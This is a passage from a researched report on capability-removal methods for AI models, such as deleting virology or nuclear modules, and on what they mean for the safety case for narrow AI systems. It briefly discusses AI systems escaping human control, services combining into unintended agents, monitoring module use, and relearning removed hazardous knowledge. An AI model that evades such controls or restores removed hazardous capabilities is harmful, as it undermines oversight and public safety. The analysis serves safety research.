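The values in every column rise with p. When the core learns from all the stories, the model improves at everything, including the topics it is supposed to lose, and relearning almost fully restores those topics.

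GRAM also has to work with any combination of modules switched on, so general training sometimes switches on a random module. Without this step, the core scored 0.98 on general stories with every module deleted, but only 0.87 with one module switched on. When a module was always on during general training, the core came to depend on the modules, and deleting them cut its score to 0.79.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

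The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights. They were trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The general papers were included so that a model without the virology module would still have learned the format of scientific papers. Otherwise, its poor predictions could have come from the unfamiliar format instead of missing virology knowledge.

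Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with four alternatives. Data filtering trained five separate models, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one domain each. LoRA froze a model trained only on general text and trained an adapter for each domain. A similar method fine-tuned a full copy of that model for each domain. MaxEnt applied unlearning after training.

GRAM and LoRA nearly matched filtering on general text, the domains they kept and the domains they removed, using a fifth of the training compute. LoRA also resisted relearning about as well as GRAM and the filtered models, while MaxEnt resisted it less well. With its virology module on, GRAM had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology, compared with about 0.95 for LoRA.

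The story experiment, with much smaller models, gives a fuller set of scores for the same methods:

| Method | General | Kept | Removed | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning of copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA scores lowest on the removed topics, but it also scores lowest on general stories, so its model is weaker overall. The difference between its general and removed-topic scores is 0.15, compared with 0.17 for GRAM and 0.18 for filtering.

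Roland and colleagues report that GRAM and LoRA did slightly better than filtering on the retained domains in the 800-million-weight test. They suggest that GRAM benefited from transfer, since its core learned from all four domains. However, when training GRAM, they also sampled domain text at three or four times its share of the data to make up for a technical weakness in their training procedure. LoRA also did well, even though each of its adapters learned from only one domain. The result is therefore weak evidence that GRAM keeps the benefit of joint training.

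LoRA's success at removal is unsurprising. Its backbone was never trained on the domain text, so deleting an adapter left behind nothing that filtering would have excluded. Roland and colleagues note that LoRA might fall behind with more domain data or longer fine-tuning.

The module's architecture seems to matter little. In models with 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as low-rank adapters and replaced LoRA's adapters with small feed-forward blocks. Neither change affected the results much. Whether the modules were trained alongside the core or afterwards mattered much more.

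### Half the labels, or several modules at once

GRAM did much better than LoRA and filtering when labels were scarce. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the training data and trained models with 400 million weights. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general text, so the shared weights learned from half of the virology text. GRAM processed unlabelled text with all its modules switched on and learning. After removal, its compute ratio on the four domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives (lower is better).

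GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. A model trained on data filtered with perfect labels scored only 0.92, probably because the domain papers also help a model learn about general text, and removing them all loses that benefit.

Absorption is again the likely reason for GRAM's advantage, though Roland and colleagues haven't tested this directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results. And they hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. It might flag every paper with "virus" in the title but miss the relevant chapter of a veterinary textbook. If the missed documents differ from the labelled ones, less of what the model learns from them may end up in the module. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for future work.

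GRAM's modules also combined better than LoRA adapters. A hospital might need virology, while a security team might need both cybersecurity and specialised code. Data filtering would require a separate model for each of the 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of four modules. GRAM predicted virology text as well with all four modules on as with only the virology module, even though it had never trained with all four together. Adding several LoRA adapters together generally made the model worse, including on general text. GRAM's practice of switching on random modules during general training may help, but Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation.

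### Do larger models forget more?

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the data in proportion. They kept virology in each model and removed the other three domains. GRAM and LoRA had results close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models had lower compute ratios on the removed domains and recovered less through relearning.

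Their explanation is that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which carry over to any domain. A larger model also learns facts specific to each domain, and a model trained without text about nuclear physics can't learn those facts from other text.

The improvement is only relative, because the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the removed domains than smaller ones. The risk of misuse depends on a model's absolute ability, so a large model with virology removed could be more dangerous than a small one with virology included.

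The relearning test also becomes easier to pass as models grow, because it always uses about half a million tokens from each removed domain. That is roughly a fifth of the about 2.4 million tokens per domain in the smallest models' training data, but only 0.2% of the about 250 million in the largest models'. Roland and colleagues point out that this shrinking share is one reason larger models recover less. A test that scaled with the training data could show a much weaker trend. They also trained only one model of each method at 2 billion and 5 billion weights, so the variation between runs at those sizes is unknown.

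### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM have to control learning from the start of training. REX, from October 2026, works on a mixture-of-experts model that already has hazardous knowledge spread through it. Jin and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. In each layer, they count how often the router chooses each expert for hazardous text and for general text, and copy the eight experts with the largest difference. An expert chosen for 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones is just a busy expert, whereas one chosen for 12% and 1% is probably specific to the domain.
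2. They scale down the originals of those eight experts, to weaken their hold on the domain without destroying their general use.
3. They continue training on both kinds of text. General text trains only the original experts, with the new ones unavailable, while hazardous text can train only the new ones. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
4. They delete the new experts.

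On Qwen3.5 with biology, the new experts were copies that stayed frozen during the third step, so hazardous text trained only the router. In that case, REX mostly changed which experts the model used for biology, while the original experts lost their share because they were weakened and fell out of use.

A control experiment on another model, Intern-S2, shows that it matters which experts are deleted. Before deletion, the model scored 79.4% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing gives 25%. Deleting the new experts lowered the score to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random lowered it only to 78.9%.

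But 64.3% is still far above guessing, and Qwen3.5 kept a similar amount. This is why Jin and colleagues add a clean-up, a light version of RMU applied to the experts that remain. The table gives Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio scores before and after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which they had removed the life sciences:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before further training | After |
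|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| RMU, the best baseline | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Clean-up only, no experts deleted | 41.6 | 78.8 |
| New experts deleted, no clean-up | 62.9 | – |
| New experts deleted, then clean-up | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| The same, with the new experts put back during training | 32.4 | 42.8 |

After deletion alone, the model kept (62.9 − 25)/(83.2 − 25), or 65%, of its original lead over guessing, so the rest of the network held enough biology to answer many of the questions. The deleted experts did too. When Jin and colleagues put them back into the cleaned-up model, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. This difference is the 48.4-point drop they report for removing the experts. It is much larger than the 18.9 points lost to deletion before the clean-up because it measures how much the experts add to a model whose other weights have already been cleaned up.

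After further training on data that contained no life sciences, the model that had gone through both steps rose to 63.0%, almost exactly where deletion alone had left it. The training undid the effect of the clean-up but not that of deletion. Intern-S2 shows the same pattern, with 64.6% after training and 64.3% after deletion alone. On a third model, Gemma 4, and in tests on cybersecurity, some of the clean-up's effect lasted as well.

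The last row is lower because much of what the model relearns about biology is stored in the restored experts and is lost when they are removed. An outsider doesn't have those experts, so 63.0% is the better guide for weights that are already public. Nobody was trying to restore the biology knowledge here, so a deliberate attempt could recover more.

### Knowledge that two domains share

Removing hazardous biology also removed some ordinary biology knowledge. The cleaned-up Qwen3.5 scored 80.1 on MMLU with the new experts and 77.2 without them, and Jin and colleagues emphasise this drop of under 3 points. The original model scored 82.4, however, so the full loss is 5.2 points. The loss was largest in the ten biology and health subjects, where accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, compared with a fall from 81.7% to 79.0% on all other subjects.

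Clean-up alone did much less damage to related subjects. On Intern-S2, accuracy in biology and health was 85.8% after clean-up alone, compared with 68.2% after deletion and clean-up. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that clean-up only suppresses answers, whereas deletion removes the underlying knowledge. If so, a developer can't use this method to get lasting removal of hazardous biology without also making the model worse at questions a medical student might ask.

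Cybersecurity knowledge was easier to separate than biology. Qwen3.5's score on the cybersecurity hazard test fell from 57.6% to 28.2% and was 27.3% after further training, while its MMLU score fell by less than 2 points. Attack techniques may overlap less with other MMLU subjects than hazardous biology does, though the model also started with a lower score on this hazard test.

Any method that removes knowledge, including data filtering, has trouble separating useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge when the two overlap. The four domains in the GRAM test were easy to label because a dataset's source, such as a repository of life-science papers, served as its label. The knowledge for making a vaccine and the knowledge for making a weapon can't be labeled so neatly, since much of it is the same. GRAM could put both in a virology module and give the module only to trusted users, but everyone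 else would then go without the vaccine knowledge too.

How success is measured also matters. SGTM and GRAM rely on loss, which averages over every word. In sentences that Roland and colleagues examined, deleting a module raised the loss mostly on specialist terms, such as "fission" and "scission", and hardly at all on ordinary words. This is the desired pattern, but predicting the right term is different from helping someone carry out a procedure. WMDP-Bio comes closer to testing usable knowledge, though it still consists of multiple-choice questions.

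No released product is reported to use any of these methods. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning, which turns a trained model into an assistant, would preserve the separation. The REX results suggest it might not, because instruction data without any biology was enough to undo the clean-up.

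Even when removal lasts, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. The SGTM team expects its models to be vulnerable to this, as filtered models are, so it treats removal as one safeguard among several.

### From text to molecules

All these experiments used language models, or small image networks in the case of gradient routing. Atomistic models would avoid one of the main difficulties, because every training structure comes from a known dataset and developers would not need a classifier to sort the data. A developer could add a GRAM-style module for OMol25 to a network trained on UMA's five datasets, let only that module learn from molecules, and then delete it.

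Whether this would remove molecular chemistry depends on what a model can learn from the other four datasets. GRAM approximates a model that never trained on the removed domain, so we can't expect it to remove more than filtering would. Filtering makes a clear difference in language models, but it may not in chemistry, because a model trained almost entirely on crystals can already have most of an organic specialist's features, as Chorna and colleagues found. A developer should therefore first train the filtered model at small scale and test it on molecules. If it already does well, removing a module won't remove that ability, however the modules are arranged.

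## What does this mean for the safety case for narrow systems?

People who favour narrow systems argue that many tools, each doing one kind of work, could bring most of the benefits of AI with much less danger than a general system. Modular designs support some of their reasons much better than others.

### The arguments for narrow systems

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could reach superhuman performance at every kind of task without anyone building a general agent. In his model, many systems would each provide a service, such as translating text, designing spacecraft or developing new systems. Developers would combine these services to do bigger jobs, much as a self-driving car combines vision with planning.

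Anthony Aguirre proposes ruling out AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Systems with one or two of these properties could go ahead, with more care for those with two. He calls AI that people can control "Tool AI", but doesn't claim that every tool is safe.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) assigns each system a tier by counting how many of the same three properties it has to a high degree. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is better than any person at its one task but neither autonomous nor general, so it belongs in tier 1 and would need a safety audit. A tier 2 system would need a numerical limit on its risk of major harm, and a tier 3 system would need a mathematical proof that people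 can control it.

Statements from 2026 focus more on how autonomous AI systems are than on how narrowly they are trained. In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) asks whether researchers need tools that design their own workflows, and warns that such tools may do more harm than the slower, human-centred way of doing science. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for trustworthy AI that amplifies human potential instead of replacing people.

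These proposals rest on four separate grounds. One is that a narrow system may have fewer dangerous capabilities. Michaud and colleagues mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in particular. Drexler argues that we can expect this because a system can't use information missing from both its training and its inputs, except what it can infer, and inference has limits. For example, nobody could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article by knowing physics but no language.

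A narrow system may also be less able to act on its own. Michaud and colleagues point out that operating in the world takes a wide range of skills, so a collection of narrow tools may be less likely to escape human control than a single system with all those skills.

Narrow systems may also be easier to inspect, because researchers have fewer mechanisms to understand and fewer properties to verify. Drexler expects neural networks to stay opaque, but thinks developers can still control what information enters each component and test components separately. A component without goals of its own also has no incentive to deceive its testers.

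The last ground is human control. Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions, and guarantees that limit what a system can do on its own. He uses "guarantee" to mean a number, such as the probability of a failure, together with a reason to believe it.

A system can satisfy some of these conditions without the others. Drexler's example is machine translation. A good translation system needs broad knowledge, including of sport, history and chemistry, but performs only the narrow task of turning one text into another. In mixtures of experts, Drexler expects developers to divide knowledge with soft boundaries, for efficiency rather than to restrict any part. Someone who wants to delete an expert for safety therefore needs more from the design than Drexler did.

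### The objection and the modular reply

The main objection is that narrow training gives up the gains of joint training. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent AI systems in any domain today are general, and they found in experiments that some narrow skills are very hard to learn without broader data. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without general AI. He argues that people can still build general AI later, once they can do so safely, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent.

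Modular designs offer a different reply, which has four premises:

1. Joint training makes a model better at the work people want from it.
2. A modular design keeps most of that improvement.
3. Developers can separate the model's parts after training.
4. Separating the parts lowers the risk.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. To show that joint training helps, a developer has to compare the joint model with the best specialist that the same computing budget allows. A specialist of the wrong size can make the gain look larger than it is, which probably happened in some of the comparisons with UMA. To show that a modular design keeps the gain, the developer has to add a modular model with matching data and computation to the comparison, and report results for each domain separately. FlexOlmo, for example, had a good average score despite a loss on code.

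Separability requires deletion tests, relearning tests and, for an extracted part, tests outside its subject. The claim about risk needs evidence about people. Testers could give one group the full model, another the reduced model and a third no model, then set them all a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. The share of the model's help that removal eliminates would be

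(success with full model − success with reduced model) / (success with full model − success with no model).

If the success rate is 40% with the full model, 25% after removal and 10% without help, removal eliminates 15 of the 30 percentage points of help, or half. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues did not measure success rates for GRAM, which they scored only by loss.

All four premises have to be true of the same model. Evidence that joint training helps atomistic models can't be combined with evidence that deletion works in language models, because neither shows that a single model has both properties.

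The premises are also in tension. Joint training helps when learning about one domain improves the weights that another domain uses, but anything the shared weights learn from a hazardous domain remains after that domain's module is deleted. A developer can reduce this conflict by letting the hazardous domain's module benefit from the shared weights while preventing the shared weights from learning from the hazardous domain. The strictest version of GRAM works this way, but it performs somewhat worse on other subjects.

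### What separation leaves in place

A developer who trains a full model and then deletes parts of it has still built the full model. Employees can use it, and a thief who copies the complete weights gets every module. If the danger comes from what a system does during training or inside the company, deleting a module before release is too late. Separation therefore limits what a developer releases much more than what it builds. Designs such as FlexOlmo are a partial exception, because separate owners train the experts and nobody has the complete system until someone combines them.

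Limits on deployment can still be useful. Companies already screen users' requests and train models to refuse harmful ones, but these defences leave the knowledge in the model, where a user with the right prompt may reach it. Companies also restrict some models to vetted customers. Roland and colleagues object that this is too coarse, since each customer gets either every capability or a model that is weaker across the board. With modules, companies can give each customer the capabilities they need. For example, a vetted biosecurity laboratory could have the virology module while everyone else uses the same model without it.

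Leaving a module out may help open releases most. Aguirre warns that people can strip the built-in safety measures from any model whose weights are public, and he wants strict limits on what developers release. A missing module, unlike a refusal, leaves nothing to strip away. An attacker has to find training data and teach the model again. That may be quite feasible, so before relying on a missing module, the developer needs to know how much data and computation the retraining would take.

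People may be worried about the shared backbone itself. A large language model trained with GRAM would still write code, plan and persuade after a developer deleted its science modules. Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, a model with high generality and high intelligence is in tier 2. Deleting the virology module removes neither property, so the model would stay in tier 2 and face the same requirements.

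Removing a subject doesn't remove the ability to plan either. Suppose that a plan has 20 steps and a system completes each one with 97% reliability. It finishes the whole plan 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of the time. If deleting a module cuts its reliability on two of the steps to 50%, the success rate falls to

0.97¹⁸ × 0.5² = 14%.

This is a large reduction, but it applies only to plans that need the deleted subject. The rate for all other plans is still 54%. A person or another system could also undo the reduction by supplying the two missing steps.

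Modules can also be put back together. Anthropic presents GRAM's 16 configurations as an advantage because a developer can match each deployment to its purpose. But evaluators have to test those configurations, and 20 modules would give about a million (2²⁰). They could test the 20 modules individually and all 190 pairs, but they would miss any danger that arises only when three or more modules are combined.

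Drexler has a similar concern about his services. He says there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working together could begin to behave like an agent nobody intended to build. One of his suggestions is to monitor which services a system uses. A system that organises food production has good reason to use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request for help synthesising neurotoxins should trigger a warning. An operator can monitor modules this way on its own servers, but nobody can do so reliably once users have downloaded them.

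However, a broad backbone can have narrow abilities. A network trained on alloys, drugs and catalysts may capture a great deal of chemistry and still have only one task, such as predicting energies and forces. Sharing a backbone across chemistry does not turn it into an agent. Drexler expects a system to lack abilities far from its task, as a vision system would lack the ability to prove theorems.

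### An atomistic model

UMA and similar models only predict energies and forces. They can't write a plan, send a message or order chemicals. UMA covers five domains, but it is broad only in subject matter, so it resembles AlphaFold in the Future of Life Institute's scheme and would be in tier 1 at most.

The objection about joint training is much weaker for such a model, because a developer can train it on all five domains and still have a system with a narrow task. The modular reply is largely unnecessary, since the model has little general ability to separate out. Modular separation would probably fail to remove dangerous chemistry anyway, because harmful and useful molecules contain the same elements, and a model trained on crystals can already have most of the features needed for organic molecules.

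Some risk remains because a chemist or a more general AI system could use an atomistic model's predictions to help design a harmful substance. The predicted energies and forces would be only a small part of that work, which also requires choosing a target, making the substance and testing it. Monitoring the whole workflow, as Drexler suggests, is more promising than deleting experts from the atomistic model.

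### A biological model with a hazardous domain

A model could learn from the genetic sequences of many organisms and have a separate module for viruses that infect people. If it can only score or generate sequences, it can't plan, so the argument about autonomy has little bearing on it. The safety case then depends on whether the model has a dangerous capability and whether deleting the module removes that capability.

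Modules could be most useful in models of biological sequences. Laboratories that develop vaccines need the viral module, but most other biologists can work without it, so a public release could leave it out. Sequences should also be easier to label than ordinary text, because databases usually record which organism each one came from.

But the viral module may not contain everything the model knows about human viruses. Viruses that infect animals or bacteria share some of their biology with those that infect people, and the core might learn enough from them to be hazardous. As with molecules, the developer could test for this by training a small model without the hazardous data. If the core does learn enough, the developer would have to either widen the hazardous domain, which would deny more people useful knowledge, or keep the weights private.

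The relearning test also has to use a realistic amount of data. Researchers have published many viral sequences, and the half-million tokens in the GRAM tests would be too few if an attacker could download far more. If a short training run on public sequences restores the capability, omitting the module only delays misuse. The case for an open release therefore depends on experiments with the particular model being released. If that model passes, the modular reply works well, because the model has no general planning ability.

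### A language model with science modules

A language model with removable modules for virology, chemistry and nuclear physics has a much broader core than a narrow system does. Deleting the modules can make some kinds of misuse harder, but the remaining model isn't narrow, because the core can still reason across subjects, write software and operate tools. If it has access to a search engine, it can look up some of the deleted knowledge, and a user can paste a textbook chapter into the prompt.

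Removable modules are therefore an extra safeguard against misuse, alongside refusals, screening and restricted accounts. They give almost no reason to think the system is less autonomous or easier to control. They may encourage developers to build broader models by making it easier to release a version that seems safe.

Extracting a small part of the model is closer to what supporters of narrow systems want, because it can greatly reduce the model's ability to act. The science model that Dong and colleagues cut out of DeepSeek-R1 lost almost all ability to do agent tasks. But it kept much of its knowledge of other subjects, and they did not try to restore the agent skills with further training. Before calling such a model narrow, a developer would have to try to restore those skills, and also test the model with tools and ordinary software around it, because these can supply memory and planning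 that the model lacks.

### Who would pay for separation?

Making a model separable costs developers some money. A modular model with a compute ratio of 0.94 on general text performs as though its developer had wasted 6% of the training, or $6 million on a $100 million run. Training five separately filtered models would cost about $500 million, so a company that already wants several versions could save a great deal by using modules. A company that wants only the strongest general model has much less reason to use them.

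Drexler expects practical incentives to favour separate components, which developers can test, reuse and replace. He sees little extra value in a general agent that contains all of their functions. Michaud and colleagues' observation about today's best models counts against that forecast, at least so far. An agent with open-ended goals would also have an obvious appeal to some customers, such as an investor who wants a system to make money with little supervision. Drexler says that people who build such agents present "particularly difficult problems".

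Roland and colleagues warn that using GRAM in a production system could be difficult and add a lot of complexity. Broad adoption would probably require regulation or customers who insist on it. In Aguirre's proposal, limits on computing power would push companies to improve smaller and more specialised systems, but governments would first have to agree to the limits.

### Labels and missing knowledge

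Some labelling errors do less harm with modules than with data filtering. The classifier described earlier caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In a collection of 100,000 documents, it might flag 8,000, of which about 3,500 would be hazardous and 4,500 harmless. Filtering deletes all 8,000, so no user benefits from the harmless ones. If the flagged documents are used to train a module instead, trusted users can still benefit from all of them. Everyone else still loses what the model would have learned from the 4,500 harmless documents.

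The classifier would also miss about 70 hazardous documents. A method like GRAM might direct part of what the model learns from them into the right module, though perhaps a smaller part if they all describe dangerous methods in everyday language.

Better labels don't help with knowledge that is useful for both medicine and weapons. Choosing where to draw the boundary then means deciding who should go without useful knowledge, and engineers can't settle that by improving a classifier.

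A capable model might also work out what its developer removed. Drexler's point about the limits of inference is most convincing for arbitrary facts. A model can't deduce the sequence of an unfamiliar virus or the result of an unpublished experiment from general principles, but it may be able to deduce a method that follows from chemistry it already knows. His example of physics without language is also much more restrictive than the language models in these experiments, which keep general science and a vast amount of text.

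This risk should grow as models become more capable, since larger models still know more about a removed subject than smaller ones do. A configuration that is safe today might not be safe with a stronger core, so each new core needs new tests, even if the list of deleted modules stays the same.

### Who would check a released configuration?

Anyone who downloads an open model can check that a module's weights are missing, but that check doesn't reveal what the remaining weights have learned. An auditor would need the training records to find out how the developer labelled the data, how often hazardous text updated the core, and whether anyone trained the core further. The auditor would also have to run a relearning test, preferably with data the developer had not seen.

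When a model runs on a company's servers, users can't see which modules are on. An auditor could test one configuration while customers receive another, through deceit or by mistake. Regular inspections of the company's servers and access logs would help. The problem is easier with open weights, because the auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of the tested file and users can confirm that theirs matches it.

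The Future of Life Institute wants national authorities to audit systems wherever people can use them, including tests with access to a model's internal workings. A modular model would make this expensive. If 30 countries each audited all 16 configurations of a GRAM model, they would carry out 480 audits. To reduce that number, countries could share results, and developers could apply for approval of only the few configurations they intend to release.

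Even a thorough audit gives a limited guarantee. If testers make 300 independent attempts to obtain a removed capability and all fail, they can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 failures in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This bound is a number with a reason to believe it, as Aguirre asks, but it applies only to attempts like the testers' own. It is little evidence of how often an attacker with a new method or a larger training budget would succeed.

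### How the EU would classify the parts

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how a company puts them on the market. According to the Act's introductory text, one indication of this generality is that a model has at least a billion weights and has learned from a large amount of data through self-supervision at scale, as language models do when they predict the next word.

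Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that meets both conditions can still fall outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

A shared backbone for chemistry would probably not count as a general-purpose model under the Act. UMA produces energies and forces, not text or images, and it learns from calculated answers instead of through self-supervision. The guidelines also give models of weather or physical systems as examples outside the definition. Training on several scientific domains does not by itself make a model general-purpose, because the definition depends on the range of tasks. The Act separately exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research.

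A large language model would still meet the definition after its developer deleted a virology module, since it could perform nearly as many tasks as before. The developer also could not avoid the duties by selling the model only as a chemistry assistant, because the definition does not depend on how a company markets a model.

An extracted part is harder to classify. A common estimate for the training computation of a language model is six operations per active weight per token. EMO, with about 1 billion active weights and 1.05 trillion tokens, therefore took about

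6 × 10⁹ × 1.05 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²¹ operations,

or 6% of the Commission's threshold. A much larger model with the same design could exceed it. Deleting three quarters of that model's experts would not reduce the computation that had gone into the remaining quarter, which could still generate text. Its developer would have to argue that the extracted part can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a high score in its own subject would not be enough to show that. The developer would need the same tests outside the subject that a safety argument requires.

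Under the guidelines, another company that extracts the part and retrains it normally counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its changes take more than a third of the original training computation. Cutting out experts and briefly retraining them would take far less. A company could therefore release a part with quite different abilities without taking on the duties of a general-purpose model provider, and the original developer might never have tested that part on its own.
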